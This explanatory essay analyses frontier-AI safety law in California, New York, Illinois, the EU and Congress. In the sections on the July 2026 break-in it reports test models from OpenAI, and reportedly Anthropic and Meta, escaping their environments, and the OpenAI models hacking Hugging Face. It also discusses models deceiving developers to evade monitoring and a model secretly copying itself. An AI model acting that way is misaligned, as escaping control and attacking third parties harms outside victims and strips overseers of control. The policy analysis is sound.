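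In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a set of safety commitments at the White House, and nine more joined them later. They promised to test their models before release, to protect them from theft and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was only slightly above 50%. Outsiders could not tell whether a low-scoring company had kept its promises, because it may have tested its models thoroughly without telling anyone.

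At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including many of the same ones, made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework that defined an intolerable level of risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Several missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

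Anthropic went further than most developers in its 2023 policy, committing to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

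Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. Anyone who relied on the original promise learned that it held only as long as Anthropic thought it wise.

### Why a revisable promise is weak evidence

A promise shows that a company is trustworthy only if a less trustworthy company would have been less willing to make it. Suppose five of ten hypothetical developers would keep a safety promise even when it became expensive. If they could break the promise without penalty, all ten would make it, and only half of the companies that promised would be reliable. If breaking it led to a heavy penalty, the five reliable developers would still promise, but perhaps only one of the other five would. Five of the six companies that promised, or 83%, would then be reliable.

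A safety promise barely binds a developer that can revise it. The promise still has some value, because a company that publicly abandons it has to explain itself to staff, customers and journalists, as Anthropic did. But the company can choose when to abandon the promise, and will be most tempted to do so when the promise starts to keep it from doing something profitable.

The state laws add a penalty, but they also require all ten developers to publish a framework. Outsiders then learn nothing from a company having one, though they can still learn a good deal from what it promises and whether it keeps those promises.

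### Using a company's own words against it

Suppose a developer's framework states that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help people make weapons, but the developer releases a model without the test. Under the new laws, the published framework and evidence that nobody ran the test would be enough for a state attorney general to prove a violation. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, or even that the test was a good one. If the developer had also announced that the model passed, the attorney general could add a charge of making a false statement.

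Turning developers' safety promises into legal duties spares legislators from deciding which tests are good. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls California's version a "very light-touch approach". It notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

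### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. After vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 was meant to carry out.

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

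Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore doesn't cover discrimination by hiring software, however many people it affects.

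| Duty | Who owes it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Model report | All frontier developers | Publish the intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts by the time of release; large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
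| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
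| Honest statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their framework |
| Whistleblowing | All frontier developers | Do not silence or punish certain employees who report dangers; large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

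The ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exception, a company that honestly misjudged a risk could face a penalty for publishing its estimate. But the exception also means that the attorney general needs evidence of what the company's staff knew at the time, and that evidence depends on internal records that engineers may be reluctant to keep.

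Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its model report breaks the Act but does not face this penalty.

The bill was once much stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed assessments of internal use from the public part of the regime and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the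 technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite and signed it in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the rewrite brought much of the law into line with California's. Illinois followed with its own law in July.

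| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Framework | Must describe the developer's approach | Must describe it "in detail" | Must describe the developer's approach |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
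| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic risk. The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has California's figures, though some guides, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still give the higher thresholds from the act's earlier version.

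New York's most useful addition is an office that can write rules. It can require developers to report more than the Act lists, such as what they did after an incident. SB 53 would have given California's attorney general the narrower power to adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it. California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature for new definitions. Developers in New York also need the office's agreement to report on internal use on a schedule other than the usual three months, whereas developers in California can announce their own. Developers pay for the New York office through a shared charge.

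Illinois adds an annual independent audit. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each departure from it and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. It also entitled the auditor to see unredacted versions of everything the developer had published under the Act.

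These are good protections against an auditor who defers to the company. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, and the law mostly refers back to the company's own framework, so a developer that has promised little will pass the audit easily.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models operate across the country. That seems right for the frameworks, since no company will want to write three. Companies may also end up following the strictest deadline and the most demanding wording everywhere.

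### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, seven months after it took effect, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered the law and that OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily.

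Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the break-in did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. This may be because of how the Act defines a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
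| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No known harm on anything like that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

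The last category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. To apply it, a lawyer would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely slipping past its controls, that the test was not designed to provoke this, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company has to decide all this for itself within 15 days, and it has an obvious reason not to report if it is in doubt.

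A near miss is often more useful to a regulator than an accident, because there is still time to act on it. Legislators could have covered more near misses but narrowed the definition instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The second request would make more difference than the first. The Act was never limited to released products, since the state's incident form must already include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The requirement of actual harm was the bigger obstacle, and the word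 "could" would remove that requirement for hacking. But OpenAI's wording would not cover a model that secretly copied itself to another OpenAI server, because the model would not have bypassed a third party's security.

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

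### California sues OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). An incident can therefore lead to a lawsuit even if it falls outside the reporting duty. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that it didn't have to report the incident.

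Unlike the disclosure rules, the lawsuit will require OpenAI to defend its conduct before a court that can demand evidence and impose a remedy. The court will also judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, not only whether OpenAI followed its own framework. No court has yet ruled on the claim, so it is too early to say how much care the law requires of a company that tests hacking agents.

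The case could also discourage openness. OpenAI disclosed an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report, and within four months the state had sued it. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, so OpenAI may not have given up much by coming forward. But the next escape may leave no outside victim to notice it, and the developer's lawyers will consider this case when they decide whether to disclose it. Compulsory reporting would solve the problem, because a company that has to report anyway loses nothing by being honest. California could also count a prompt and complete report as a reason to reduce a penalty.

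### Who may raise the alarm

If a company decides that an incident isn't reportable, the state will probably hear of it only from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

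The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. An employee who loses her job need only show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. When someone reports a concern anonymously, a large developer must also update that person every month on what it is doing about the concern.

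Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted and narrowed who qualifies for protection, excluding contractors, for example. An engineer who builds a model's training software may see a danger before the safety team does, but the new rules don't cover her unless managing such risks is part of her job.

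An older California law, which SB 53 leaves intact, protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. Neither law clearly protects her, however, if what she has seen is dangerous but legal. That is quite likely in a field where the law sets so few standards, and the July break-in shows that a serious event may not even be reportable. Extending the definition to everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, would cost the state almost nothing.

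### The first year of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer and colleagues, reviews California's approach and explains the reasoning behind it. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. The report lists choices still open to California, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that the state needs stronger evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates AI research.

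People involved in the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the issue. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show that companies and their overseers recruit from the same small pool of experts, though they don't discredit the analysis.

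So far, California has mostly trusted companies to comply with SB 53 rather than checking that they do. The Act itself provides for no inspections or audits, and the Office of Emergency Services mainly reads what companies send. No public penalty appears to have been imposed under the Act in its first eleven months, which could mean that companies are complying or that nobody has checked closely enough to find out. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, so until then outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received, if any.

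### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act also relies on frameworks that companies write, but it adds a legal standard. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider that followed its own framework could still break the law if the framework did too little about a serious risk.

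Since these duties are very general, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets them out in detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

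The Code's rules on incidents fit the July break-in much better. Signatories must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A hack of another company's systems would count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was injured. How far these duties apply to a model that its developer has not yet put on the market is less certain.

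The AI Office can demand documents from a model provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It does not appear to have announced any fines in the four months since that power took effect, which is too short a time for a contested investigation to finish.

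The size of the penalty affects whether a company will keep an inconvenient promise. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion might realise, just before a launch, that it has skipped a required test. Running the test would delay the launch by a month and cost $50 million in lost sales (these figures are also invented).

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | 3% of $10 billion = $300 million |
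| Cost of obeying | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of the full penalty needed to make obeying cheaper | Impossible, even at 100% | About 17% |

The comparison is a little unfair to California, because the attorney general might count several violations and a public lawsuit could drive away the company's customers and staff. But those indirect losses would have to provide nearly all the deterrence. Even with the original maximum penalty of $10 million, they would have had to provide most of it.

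### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Suppose two developers' systems for monitoring their AI agents both fail for a week. The first company committed in its framework to stop all agents within an hour of such a failure. The second wrote that it monitors agents "where appropriate". Both leave their agents running. Under California law, the first could owe a penalty for breaking its framework, while the second has probably done nothing wrong, although its agents were just as dangerous.

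At the next annual review, the first company's lawyers will recommend adopting the second company's wording. SB 53 allows the change if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law requires a company to keep its promises while they are in force, but lets the company weaken them. Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause in the same way under a law like this.

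Some parts of the laws discourage vague frameworks. A framework that left out one of the ten topics would not comply. New York requires detail, and its new office could write rules defining what that means. Vague frameworks may also look bad to business customers, or to researchers who score companies on their openness. No court or regulator has yet had to decide how specific a framework must be, and the first such decision will probably matter more than the size of the penalties.

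Defenders of the approach reply that fixed standards would be worse. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI would soon outpace detailed rules, so legislators should start by making developers disclose what they do. The Carnegie report warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, though it adds that waiting can leave society exposed. For example, a law passed in 2023 might have required tests that every new model now passes or recognises as tests. Companies would still have to run them and could cite the results as proof of safety.

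SB 53 offers some support for this. Its definition of a critical safety incident is one of the few things that legislators fixed precisely, and it missed the first major case. But the failure also shows the limits of the reply, because it didn't result from technology overtaking the legislators. They named an AI system escaping its developer's control among the dangers in the Act, but in most cases they chose to require a report only after actual harm.

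The reply is persuasive about technical thresholds, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much, because nobody knows the right figure and it may change within months. It is much less persuasive about duties that don't depend on the state of the technology. A company can report every escape within 72 hours, keep its records, let an auditor see them and protect any employee who speaks up, whatever its models can do. Legislators could write these duties into law now and leave the thresholds to the companies, provided a regulator can send back a framework that is too vague to test. New York's law comes closest to this approach, and the Illinois audit would complement it. California's AB 1, which would place auditors inside AI companies, would also support this approach.

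### The federal proposals

Congress is considering three bills that would give the federal government more influence over what counts as safe enough. None had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

Two federal bills would change the role of a company's own safety framework to different degrees. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a vague framework could remain an advantage until the regulator threatened to block a model. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need an official's approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would gain nothing from promising little. However, the official may have no reliable way to measure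 safety either, and could end up approving everything or delaying harmless models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties such as Hugging Face. Under such a rule, the victim of a break-in would not have to depend on a state's definition of an incident or on whether the developer had followed its own framework. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

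None of the bills would override stricter state laws. California and New York both allow a developer to meet the state's incident reporting duty by following a federal one that is at least as strict. For now, though, the White House favours a federal approach based on self-regulation rather than government oversight. Heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump at the end of September to endorse that approach, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law built on that approach could return American developers to the voluntary promises of 2023.
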